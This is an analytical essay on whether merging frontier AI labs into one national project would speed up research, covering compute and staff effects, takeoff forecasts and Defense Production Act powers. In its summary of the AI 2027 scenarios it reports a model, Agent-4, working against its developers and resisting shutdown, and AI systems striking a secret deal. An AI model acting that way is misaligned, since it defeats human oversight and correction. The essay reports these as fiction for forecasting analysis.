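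The 29% in the example based on Kim's figures is a reasonable starting point for estimating staff losses. Good pay, wartime urgency and a lack of other frontier labs to join might reduce the loss to 15%, only slightly above ordinary turnover. If the leader's own researchers left as often as the acquired ones and a few more people refused on principle, the loss would be about 35%. Strict clearance rules could push it higher still. If they excluded a quarter of all researchers and 29% of the rest left, the project would lose nearly half its staff.

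Staff departures are one of the reasons research slows down, so adding the lost staff to the lost months would count some of the damage twice. The estimate covers only the transition. If bureaucracy kept the project 10% slower than a private lab, it would lose another 1.2 months every year.

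## How much faster would progress be, and for how long?

With 3.25 times as much compute and the same staff, the leading project's research would go about 1.5 times as fast. If its rivals' researchers joined too, it would go about twice as fast. This advantage shrinks as the easier ideas run out, and it could disappear within about three years if the leader was going to win most of its rivals' chips anyway. It could last much longer if the merger happens after AI systems are doing most of the research.

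### From compute to research speed

A research production function is a formula that gives the rate of progress from the inputs to research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one for AI labs. In its simplest form it is

$$\dot{A} = \theta\,A^{\phi}\left(K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}\right)^{\lambda}$$

- *A* is the efficiency of the lab's algorithms, and $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves.
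- *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour.
- *γ* is the compute weight, between 0 and 1. The higher it is, the more research depends on compute rather than labour.
- *λ* is the parallelisation penalty, which is at most 1. If it is 1, doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If it is 0.6, doubling them raises the pace only 1.5-fold, because people repeat one another's work or have to wait for one another's results.
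- *φ* describes how past progress affects new progress. Below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more work than the last.
- *θ* is a constant that sets the units.

If a merger multiplies compute by *m* and changes nothing else, research speeds up by a factor of $m^{\gamma\lambda}$. Take 0.6 for both the compute weight and the penalty. The multiplier of 3.25, which comes from Dean's forecast for the end of 2027, then gives 3.25^0.36, or about 1.5. The multiplier of 3.5 for the end of 2025 gives 1.6. Other values of the two parameters change the result a good deal:

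| Speed-up from 3.25 times the compute | Penalty 0.4 | Penalty 0.6 | No penalty (1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute weight 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Compute weight 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Compute weight 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Some evidence supports the compute weight. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if a lab spends its money efficiently, an input's weight equals its share of the research budget. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which would put the compute weight at up to two-thirds. The penalty is harder to estimate, so the value of 0.6 is an illustration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, explains that historical data can't separate the penalty from other parameters, such as how quickly ideas get harder to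 find.

If the merger also multiplies labour, by a factor *n*, the speed-up becomes

$$m^{\gamma\lambda} \times n^{(1-\gamma)\lambda}.$$

Suppose again that five labs have 1,000 researchers each and that 29% leave after the merger. The leader's staff still rises from 1,000 to 3,550, and research goes about 2.1 times as fast. If half of all the researchers left, the figure would be 1.9. Departures make little difference in the formula because it treats all researchers as equally good. The loss is larger if the best ones leave first.

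It also leaves out work that takes a fixed time. A large training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). A project with more chips could finish the same run sooner, but labs have usually preferred to make the next run bigger.

### Can labour replace compute?

The formula above assumes that labour can replace compute to a moderate degree. A lab short of chips might plan its experiments more carefully, for example, and so need fewer of them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If staff become 1% more expensive relative to chips, an efficient lab raises its ratio of chips to staff by *σ* per cent. Whitfill and Wu's full formula replaces the term in brackets with

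$$\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

In the simple version, *σ* is 1. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a lab with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds research back. At 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

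Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the wages, headcounts and compute of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 from one version of the model and −0.10 from another. A negative *σ* is impossible in theory, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first version treats all research compute as the same. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff, and labs bought far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution. The second version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the lab's largest models. Those models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive even though chips got cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, which suggests that staff could not replace them.

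The data are not enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but such a large gap is a reason to distrust the estimates.

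The dispute matters less for the immediate gain from a merger than for most questions about AI progress, because a merger can increase both inputs at once. With a compute weight and penalty of 0.6, the speed-ups are:

| Elasticity of substitution | 3.25 times the compute, same staff | 3.25 times both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.61 (the value in *GATE*, which Tadepalli also uses) | 1.4 | 2.0 |
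| 1 (the simple formula) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate) | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The first row assumes that the leader already had exactly the right balance of chips and staff. If the leader was short of chips, extra compute would help even if chips and staff must be used in fixed proportions, until staff became the scarce input. Seizing rivals' data centres without hiring their researchers is therefore riskier than a full merger.

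If experiments need to be close to full size, the project also has to choose between faster research and bigger models. With 3.25 times the chips, it could run 3.25 times as many experiments at the old size. If it instead used the extra chips to make its largest model 3.25 times bigger, it would have a better model, but each useful experiment would need 3.25 times as much compute. The project could then run no more experiments than before, so research would be no faster.

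Whether research labour can substitute for compute matters far more once AI systems can supply that labour in huge quantities. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls a shortage of compute for experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea that these systems could speed up progress without more hardware. Dean expects the same shortage, so he limits how many research agents the leading company runs in 2027. More agents would leave too little compute for the experiments they propose. If he is right, chips will be worth more than people to a merged project by then. But Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, since researchers can already predict some larger-scale results from very small experiments and may get better at it.

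### Why the gain happens once

A merged project already has its domestic rivals' chips, so how long its advantage lasts depends on how fast the leading lab's share of the world's compute would have grown without a merger. If that share had grown 1.5-fold a year, as in Dean's forecast, the leading lab would have matched the project's share in about 2.9 years, and the merger only brings that concentration forward. If competition would have kept the labs' shares level, the project keeps its 3.25-fold advantage in chips for as long as it holds together.

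The speed-up in research fades in both cases, because a project that has moved ahead has used up the easier ideas. How quickly it fades depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times algorithms double in efficiency when total research effort doubles. In the formula above, *r* equals λ/(1 − φ). Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 for *r*, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. With a penalty λ of 0.6, φ is then 0.4.

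The table also assumes that the leader's staff would grow 2.3-fold a year with or without the merger, the rate that Tadepalli cites for OpenAI. It compares the merged project's effective compute with what the leader would have had alone. It leaves out pooled staff, pooled methods and the disruption of merging. The months are how long the unmerged leader would have taken to close the gap at its usual rate of growth.

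| Years after the merger | Lead if shares had stayed level | In months | Lead if the leader's share had kept rising | In months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 times | 9 | 3.25 times | 6 |
| 1 | 4.4 times | 11 | 2.9 times | 6 |
| 2 | 5.2 times | 12 | 2.0 times | 4 |
| 3 | 5.7 times | 13 | 1.2 times | 1 |

At Dean's growth rates, a 3.25-fold jump in chips equals nearly a year of compute growth, but the table starts at only six to nine months because the merger adds chips without improving algorithms. Without the merger, the leader's effective compute would have grown through both, closing the gap sooner than growth in chips alone.

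With level shares, the project's algorithms would at first improve 1.5 times as fast as the leader's would have, falling to 1.3 times after a year and 1.1 times after two. They would end up about twice as efficient as the leader's would have been and keep that lead. With a rising share, the speed-up would fall to 1.1 times after one year. After two, the project's algorithms would improve slightly more slowly than the leader's would have, because the project would have fewer easy ideas left and not many more chips.

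The 2025 trend looks more like the case with level shares. OpenAI's share of the five labs' combined compute rose from 26% to 28%, according to the estimates in the compute section. At that pace, it would need about 15 years to gain what a merger would give it at once. The forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will pull away from the others suggests that shares won't stay level, although the two would still be competing with each other.

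The labs as a group were also gaining share from other users in 2025. They had between 38% and 51% of the chips running worldwide at the end of the year, so a project formed then could still have roughly doubled its share. Epoch AI warns that growth from taking a larger share runs out, and that the total build-out would then have to speed up for the labs to keep scaling at the same rate. That would require dramatic economic changes, and a merger would bring the labs to that point sooner.

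### When AI does the research

With human researchers, the pace of later progress depends mostly on how quickly new chips and staff arrive, which a merger doesn't change. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms also increase the research workforce, so reaching one improvement early means reaching the next one sooner too.

Whitfill and Wu model this by supposing that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. The number of copies a lab can run is then proportional to its chips times the efficiency of its algorithms. If the copies far outnumber the human staff, the simple formula becomes

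$$\dot{A} \propto A^{\phi+(1-\gamma)\lambda}\,K^{\lambda}$$

If AI systems do all the research labour, compute provides both the labour and the experiments, so the speed-up from a merger is $m^{\lambda}$ instead of $m^{\gamma\lambda}$. With the same values as before, 3.25 times the chips would make research 2.0 times as fast with no extra staff, compared with 1.5 times when people do the research. If AI systems do half the labour, research would be 1.8 times as fast.

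Every later step also takes the merged project half as long. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months of full automation. A merged project would have the same algorithms after nine months. In the nine months before the unmerged leader reached that point, the merged project would work at twenty times today's pace or more, making about fifteen years of progress at today's rate. Real bottlenecks would probably make this lead much smaller, but even a tenth of it would be more than the merger gains in the table above.

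Whether the gap keeps widening depends on the exponent on *A*. If it is above 1, progress speeds up even without more chips, and the merged project keeps pulling further ahead. With the values used here the exponent is 0.64, so progress slows down, and the gap stops growing once the project's algorithms are about seven times as efficient as the leader's would have been. If labour and compute are substitutes, the relevant exponent is *φ* + *λ*, which is exactly 1 with the same values. If they are complements, a shortage of compute stops the acceleration unless *φ* itself is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. The dispute over substitution therefore matters a great deal here, though it made little difference to the immediate gain.

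Direct estimates also leave the question open. For substitutes, the condition is that *r* is above 1. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, about 1.2 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew each uncertain input at random, progress became self-sustaining 49% of the time, though Tadepalli cautions against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, which might stop the process.

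Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for the process to have already begun, each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the engineers who reported a fourfold boost from Claude were right, the boost was only 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing.

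Davidson and Houlden estimate that, after full automation, there is about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. If they are right, the most likely result is a burst of progress that moves the leader several years ahead and then slows down. A merged project would go through the burst first, and for a while its lead over a foreign rival could be very large. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in this way. How long the lead lasted would depend on whether the rival could steal or copy the results.

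### Before or after automation

A merger long before automation may have little effect on the burst of progress. If the leader's share would have kept rising, a merger three years before automation would leave the project with no more chips than the leader would have had by then anyway. A merger one year before would make automated research 1.6 times as fast, and a merger at the moment of automation would make it 2.0 times as fast. If the important progress takes one year, the leader could not match this increase in time by buying and renting chips, because that would take 2.9 years.

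Disruption loses more progress as research speeds up. Stopping work for six months today would lose six months of progress, but if research were ten times faster, it would lose as much progress as the labs now make in five years. That is a reason to finish reorganising before research is automated, but staff departures would do less harm afterwards, which is a reason to wait. Pooling the chips early and leaving the labs' teams alone until AI can do more of their work would avoid some of the lost progress and some of the harm from departures.

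A government would also have trouble choosing when to merge the labs, because nobody knows when automation will be complete. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. If the share keeps rising at a similar rate, a government that needs a year to organise a merger would have to start well before anyone could be sure the merger was needed.

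### The break-even delay

Suppose that a merger is worth one year of trend growth, as Berg and Ho estimated. One year without any progress would cancel it, and so would two years at half speed or four years at three-quarters speed. These figures come from the previous section's formula for months lost, which treats all progress as if it stopped or slowed together. In a real merger new chips would keep arriving while the researchers sorted themselves out, and the extra chips would make up for some of the lost work. The model behind the earlier table can include both effects. It gives the time until the merged project falls behind where the leader would have been alone:

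| During the disruption | If the leader's share had kept rising | If shares had stayed level |
|---|---|---|
| Research stops completely | 10 months | 17 months |
| Research runs at half speed | 22 months | Never |

Half speed here means half of what the project could do with its larger stock of chips. If shares had stayed level, a project that always ran at half speed would still have about twice the effective compute that the leader would have had alone. With a year at half speed, the previous section's middle estimate, the project would be ahead by a factor of 1.7 if the leader's share had kept rising and 2.8 if it had not. A forced merger with two years at half speed would leave the project slightly behind if the leader's share had kept rising, and ahead by a factor of 2.5 if it had not.

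## How do takeoff forecasts treat the merger?

Forecasts written as stories are more likely to include a merger than mathematical models are. In *AI 2027*, the most detailed of the stories, an American merger multiplies the leading company's compute by 2.5. The merger happens in only one of the two endings, where the added compute mostly makes up for a deliberate slowdown. Aschenbrenner predicted a merger without estimating how much compute it would add. The main models represent either one leading developer or a whole economy, so anyone who wants to study a merger has to add it to the model themselves. Hardly any forecast subtracts the time that reorganising would take.

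### China merges first

Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine two leading AI companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China. In their scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China's leaders then start to nationalise AI research. At first the Chinese companies share only ideas, because their chips are still in use for earlier work. By the end of the year they also share model weights and divide jobs between their data centres, so that one site might train a new model while another produces synthetic data for it.

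The new collective starts with almost half of China's AI compute, or about 6% of the world's total. The rest runs services such as video recommendations or is in small, scattered clusters. More than 80% of new chips go to a Centralized Development Zone, a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant with a giant data centre and housing for researchers. The zone has about 2 million H100-equivalents (40% of China's AI compute) by February 2027 and about 5 million (60%) by August.

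The *AI 2027* summary page puts the zone at 10% of world compute, similar to a single top American lab. In the full scenario, China as a whole has 10% in August 2027, so the zone would have about 6%.

Kokotajlo and colleagues never give DeepCent's own compute before the merger, so the one-time gain from the merger can't be calculated. Their figures do show how much of the later growth comes from centralisation. The collective has roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. By August 2027 it has about 6.3 million, counting another 15% of China's compute that DeepCent uses outside the zone. This fourfold rise combines 2.8-fold growth in China's total stock with a 1.5-fold gain from centralisation.

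This is also the one place where *AI 2027* describes the technical difficulties of pooling. DeepCent needs more chips than OpenBrain for the same computing power because its chips are weaker. They also come from several makers, and some cannot run Nvidia's software. Its training code is therefore more complicated, runs more slowly and fails more often. But China has just stolen Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, and uses it to work on these problems. Within a month or so, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans do. Human engineers would probably need several months, so the short delay depends on having an AI that is already almost as good as the best research engineers.

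By August 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain. The merger doesn't fully explain this, because the stolen model also saved China a lot of work. DeepCent's research still progresses half as fast as OpenBrain's, mainly because it has half the compute.

### The American plan, and the ending that uses it

In the story, American officials first discuss nationalising OpenBrain in February 2027. Tech leaders who advise the president warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for stricter security terms in OpenBrain's defence contract. By August, OpenBrain's AI has made its research 25 times as fast as it would be with people alone. The White House now draws up its contingency plan to take the trailing companies' data centres.

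In October a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4, OpenBrain's newest model, may be working against its developers. A committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 and the government leaves the rivals' data centres alone. In December 2027, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every kind of mental work.

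In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. Agent-4 could make research 70 times as fast, but Safer-1 makes it only 20 times as fast, and DeepCent is catching up. So in November the president negotiates a merger to protect OpenBrain's lead. He uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial output for national defence, to close the AGI projects of the five biggest trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

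| Share of world compute | Before the merger | After it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| All other American users | 50% | 20% |
| China | 10% | 10% |
| OpenBrain ÷ China | 2 | 5 |

The companies' leaders accept token payments and do not sue. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain, and the committee grows to include five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that taking data centres from unwilling owners would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". They reply to anyone who thinks a merger unlikely that the government could secure the owners' cooperation by giving them a share of the power.

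In the scenario, American users have 70% of the world's compute, but OpenBrain gets only 50%, because the remaining 20% is in small clusters, runs critical services or would be too hard to secure. The project can therefore use about 71% of American compute.

The forecast does not allow for time lost to the merger. The negotiations, the sale and the change of management all happen in November 2027, and the merged project reaches superintelligence the following April. By the middle estimate given earlier, a merger under one management would lose six months, which is longer than this whole period. Even a three-month loss would take up more than half of it.

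The scenario leaves out staff losses from a merger mainly because AI automates the research. OpenBrain introduces security clearances in May 2027 and loses some foreign staff, some people with suspect political views and some who worry about AI safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the loss "only somewhat costly", because AI already does so much of the work. In June, removing all the human researchers would still slow research by half. By December, AI systems do all the AI research in both countries, so it would hardly matter if a rival's staff resigned.

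That argument is convincing for departures but less so for everything else. An AI that writes excellent code still has to wait for someone to sign a contract, connect two sites or approve access to a secure building. *America's Superintelligence Project* draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, lab researchers, constitutional lawyers and data centre designers. It concludes that setting up and securing a national project would not be easy.

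### What the added compute does in the story

In December 2027, after the merger, OpenBrain's models are still only about as capable as DeepCent's, because OpenBrain gave up its best one. But OpenBrain now has five times as much compute as DeepCent, and China's leaders begin to fear a lead they could never close. They want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if the Americans refuse.

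OpenBrain first uses its resources for safety. Hundreds of researchers who study how to keep AI under human control join the project. They train one model after another, reading each one's reasoning to check whether it has learned the intended goals. This produces Safer-2, which is more capable and better behaved than Safer-1. Many of the models trained in the process fail, so the work needs chips as well as people.

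By February 2028 OpenBrain is slowly pulling ahead. Its new model, Safer-3, makes its research 200 times as fast, while DeepCent's model makes DeepCent's research 150 times as fast. The ratio of these speed-ups, 1.3, understates the difference in research speed, because Kokotajlo and colleagues define the speed-up by comparing a lab that uses AI with the same lab without it. OpenBrain has five times the compute, so it can run more experiments and would be faster than DeepCent even without AI. With the parameter values used earlier, five times the compute makes human research about 1.8 times as fast, so OpenBrain's research would go about 2.4 times as fast as DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also contribute to OpenBrain's lead by slowing China's progress by 40%.

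In July 2028 the two countries' AI systems negotiate a secret deal. The American system gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger. The merger gives the American side bargaining power and some time for safety work, and superintelligence arrives four months later than in the ending without a merger. Comparing the two endings doesn't isolate the merger's effect on speed, because the merged project also stops using Agent-4, its fastest researcher. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not write a version in which OpenBrain gets the extra chips and keeps Agent-4.

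Such a version would probably be faster and much more dangerous. If the White House had carried out its plan in August, before anyone suspected the models, the extra compute would have gone to Agent-4 a few weeks later. The good outcome depends on OpenBrain finding the problem and shutting the model down before it receives the chips.

The merger is also not part of the best guess in AI 2027. Its authors wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation, then returned to the branching point and asked what would most likely leave people in control instead. They do not recommend many of the choices in either ending. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, but that their median dates were somewhat later. A later merger might add less, because the multiplier shrinks as the leader's share of compute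 grows.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) shortens OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, the assumption in the group's original scenario that matters most for a merger. The rivals were three to nine months behind in the original. The new scenario has two strong rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind, because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

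A closer race would make a merger worth more if the labs' compute were also close. Suppose three equal labs shared the 50% of world compute that a merged project could use. Each would have about 17%, and merging them would multiply the leader's compute by 3 instead of 2.5. The labs would also find it harder to agree on whose models to keep. In the new story, Agent-4 does not accept being shut down, which removes the step that made the first merger relatively safe.

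### Aschenbrenner's political prediction

In *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues from how governments behave, and he says his main claim is a prediction, not a recommendation. His model is the spring of 2020. In late February almost nobody in America took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than a tenth of GDP. He expected AI to follow the same course. Scientists and officials would gradually come to agree that AGI was near, the first frightening demonstrations would appear, and by 2026 or 2027 people in Washington would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs might finally make the government act.

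The merger follows from this change of mood. Aschenbrenner wants to "bundle Western efforts", with the best scientists in one place and every available GPU in use, but he does not estimate how many GPUs the labs have together or how much faster the project would go. The growth in compute in his chapter comes from construction. He expected companies to train models on clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, and the national project to build a trillion-dollar cluster in record time. He does not say how much of the trillion dollars would be new money, which a reader would need to know before adding a merger multiplier to those figures.

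He also leaves out any loss from merging, although he expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as it was with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, an official committee gave Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and he had to wait months for it. Leo Szilard believed that official slowness had delayed the bomb by at least a year. If a modern government wasted a year before starting, the labs would keep improving their models in the meantime, so less progress would be lost than if a merged project stopped work for a year.

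He tells people who distrust governments that he distrusts them too, but that security leaves no alternative. He is responding to an objection about competence with an argument about security, and he leaves the question of speed open. The joint venture he proposes might avoid some of the disruption of nationalising the labs. He also wants the project to have a large enough lead to use part of it for safety work, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending.

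*Soft Nationalization* doubts the prediction of a merger, while Hadshar and Davidson cannot tell whether one would speed up research. Neither *AI 2027* nor Aschenbrenner's chapter gives an estimate that settles the question. A merger in 2026, when people still direct most research, would be a much harder test of their view than one in late 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when AI does the work.

### Forecasts that start from chips

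Among quantitative forecasts, only Berg and Ho's estimates consolidation separately. They contrast their newer data with Aschenbrenner's and find that by the end of 2027, a unified project could train at a scale that Epoch AI had previously examined for 2030. They estimate that consolidation alone would gain one year, but this allows almost no time for a transition, and a six-month delay would halve the gain.

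Dean's forecast includes China's unification but no American merger. He projects that the leading company's compute will grow 40-fold between March 2025 and December 2027, because the world's stock will grow tenfold and the company's share of it fourfold. The American merger in the slowdown ending would multiply that growth by another 2.5, to 100-fold.

A footnote in the PDF edition of *AI 2027* mistakenly gives OpenBrain too many chips. Its calculation of Agent-4's training uses 100 million H100-equivalents in September 2027, which is the entire world's stock at the end of that year in Dean's forecast. OpenBrain's 20% share would be at most 20 million, rising to only about 50 million after the merger.

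### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, presents the model that later work most often starts from. He measures takeoff from when AI could do 20% of the mental work in today's economy to when it could do all of it. His best guess was that this would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute, and his median estimate was that it would last about three years.

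The model has no labs that could merge. It tracks the largest training run in the world, which depends on

$$\text{world compute} \times \text{share used for the largest run} \times \text{efficiency of algorithms}.$$

A merger would raise the middle term, the share of the world's compute used for the largest run. Suppose the leader has 10% of the world's compute and uses a fifth of it for its largest run, so the share is 2%. If a merger multiplies the leader's compute by 3.5 and the project still uses a fifth for one run, the share rises to 7%. Davidson lets this share rise gradually up to a ceiling, and faster once AI becomes valuable enough to attract heavy investment. To imitate a merger, a user would make the share grow very fast for a short time and raise the ceiling if the jump went past it.

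A user could also imitate the merger with a sudden rise in chip spending, but this is a worse substitute because it enlarges the world's stock of chips. Everyone else in the model then gets more compute as well.

How much the jump shortens takeoff depends on when the merger happens. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3.5 is about a seventh of the 10,000-fold gap. If effective compute grew at a steady rate and crossed that gap in three years, a merger in the middle of takeoff would shorten takeoff by about five months. A merger before takeoff would make both takeoff and superintelligence come earlier, but takeoff would last about as long.

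Raising the share captures only part of a merger's effect. Davidson treats research on algorithms as a worldwide activity, in which no leader's researchers have more chips than their rivals. In his model, a larger training run speeds up that research only by producing a better AI that can do more of it. A real merged project could also run more experiments from the start.

### The newer models

The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* has no compute variable that a user could change. Kokotajlo and colleagues first estimate how long people alone would need to improve the software from one milestone to the next, for example from an AI that codes as well as the best engineer to one that does every kind of AI research. Then they divide by how much AI would speed up the work. To model a merger, a user would have to shorten the human-only estimate. With the parameter values used earlier, 2.5 times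 the compute would make human research 1.4 times as fast, so a four-year step would take just under three years. The project could also run more AI researchers, which would increase the AI speed-up.

The AI Futures Project has since replaced this method with a fuller simulation, the AI Futures Model. It uses forecasts of one leading developer's compute and staff to simulate AI taking over the developer's coding and then the rest of its research. A user could add a merger by raising compute at a chosen date, and also staff if the rivals' researchers joined. The user would also have to lower the growth rate of compute after that date, because the project could no longer take chips from American rivals.

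*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation, uses one stock of compute and one level of algorithmic efficiency for the whole economy to simulate how investment and automation affect growth. In effect, it treats all developers as already merged. Multiplying its compute by 3.5 to represent a merger would add chips that don't exist. A user would first have to divide the stock between several labs, which the model was not built to do.

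Forethought's work on software-driven takeoff, including Davidson and Houlden's estimates, is about how far AI could improve its own algorithms without more hardware. Holding the number of chips fixed makes the question clearer but rules out a merger by assumption. The easiest way to add one is to raise the speed of research when AI takes over the research, for example by the factor of 2.0 calculated earlier for 3.25 times the compute. That increase would change how soon the project reached a given level of capability, but not whether progress kept accelerating.

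| Forecast | Does it include a merger? | Compute multiplier | Cost of integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | In China, from mid-2026 | Unknown | A month or so of inefficient chips |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Also in the US, November 2027 | 2.5 in the US | 29% of American compute, but no time |
| *Situational Awareness* | Predicts one by 2027 or 2028 | No estimate | No estimate |
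| Berg and Ho | Yes, by the end of 2027 | 4 to 5 | None |
| Dean | In China, by the end of 2027 | Unknown | None |
| Davidson's 2023 model | No | User can raise the largest run's share of chips | None |
| AI Futures Model | No | User can raise the leader's compute | None |
| *GATE* | Treats all compute as one stock | Already in the total | None |
| Forethought's software models | No | User can raise the initial speed of research | None |

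A forecast that leaves out the merger is not necessarily too slow, because it may already include growth in the leader's share of compute. Dean expects ordinary competition to quadruple that share by the end of 2027, a larger gain than the factor of 2.5 from the merger in the slowdown ending.

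## Could a government force the merger, and how would other countries respond?

The US government could probably redirect many of the labs' chips under existing laws. Combining the companies against their owners' wishes would almost certainly require a new act of Congress, and no law could make researchers do their best work for a project they dislike. As of early November 2026, no government had publicly begun to merge its leading AI labs. If the United States did so and China followed, the American lead in compute might be about the same as before the mergers.

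### Ordering chips

Officials would probably try the Defense Production Act first. According to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, the act's main powers allow the president to put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders, lend or grant money to expand production, and let competitors make agreements that antitrust law would normally forbid.

A priority order could move rented chips from one lab to another while both labs stayed independent. Suppose the government orders a million H100-equivalents of computing time from Anthropic's cloud suppliers and gives it to a project led by OpenAI. The suppliers must fill that order before they serve Anthropic. Anthropic could normally sue them for breaking their contracts, but Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* quotes a section of the Act that protects companies from damages when they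 comply with an order. The government would pay for the computing time, so this amounts to compulsory renting. If OpenAI got all the compute that Anthropic used at the end of 2025, OpenAI's compute would rise 1.7-fold.

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of the chips their labs use. To redirect these chips, the government would probably need an allocation order, which the Act also permits for materials, services and facilities. Officials have rarely used this power since the Cold War. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves in the country during the Covid-19 pandemic, but giving one company's data centres to its rival would be a much bigger step.

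The president can control how a material is distributed across the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot get enough of it without serious disruption. Lawyers could argue about whether taking chips from four companies counts as controlling the market. A bill from the US House of Representatives (2026) would limit such control to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days. That is about as long as the merger's transition might take. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* reports that the House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

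Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and they had already lapsed for a time in late 2025. In October, the administration was still announcing plans to use the Act's funding to increase fuel production, although CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that experts were sceptical. A lapse would stop the government from issuing new priority orders, but companies would still have to carry out contracts made under earlier ones.

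The Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so the president could order Google to provide computing time but could not order a Google researcher to work for OpenAI.

### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic change its terms of service. It instead designated the company a supply chain risk, as jhallard recounts. Since the Pentagon did not carry out its threat, the dispute left the legal question open.

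The government would have its strongest case if it demanded a model that Anthropic already sells. Even then, Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer refuses the supplier's usual terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. The dispute between the government and Anthropic was over Anthropic's usual terms.

A demand for a model that behaves differently is harder to defend, because the same rules let a supplier refuse to provide something it doesn't sell. jhallard, who does not claim to offer a legal analysis, says it is unclear whether the Act can force companies to make new products, even ones the government can describe exactly, such as ventilators and N95 masks. Specifying how a retrained model should behave would be much harder, and an order to change its behaviour might raise new constitutional questions.

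A merger would require Anthropic to hand over things it does not sell, including the weights of its best models and its research code. The Act may not cover even an altered version of an existing product, so it is unlikely to cover these. In *AI 2027*, the president uses the Act to close rival projects and sell their compute, which goes well beyond giving defence orders priority.

### Agreements between rivals

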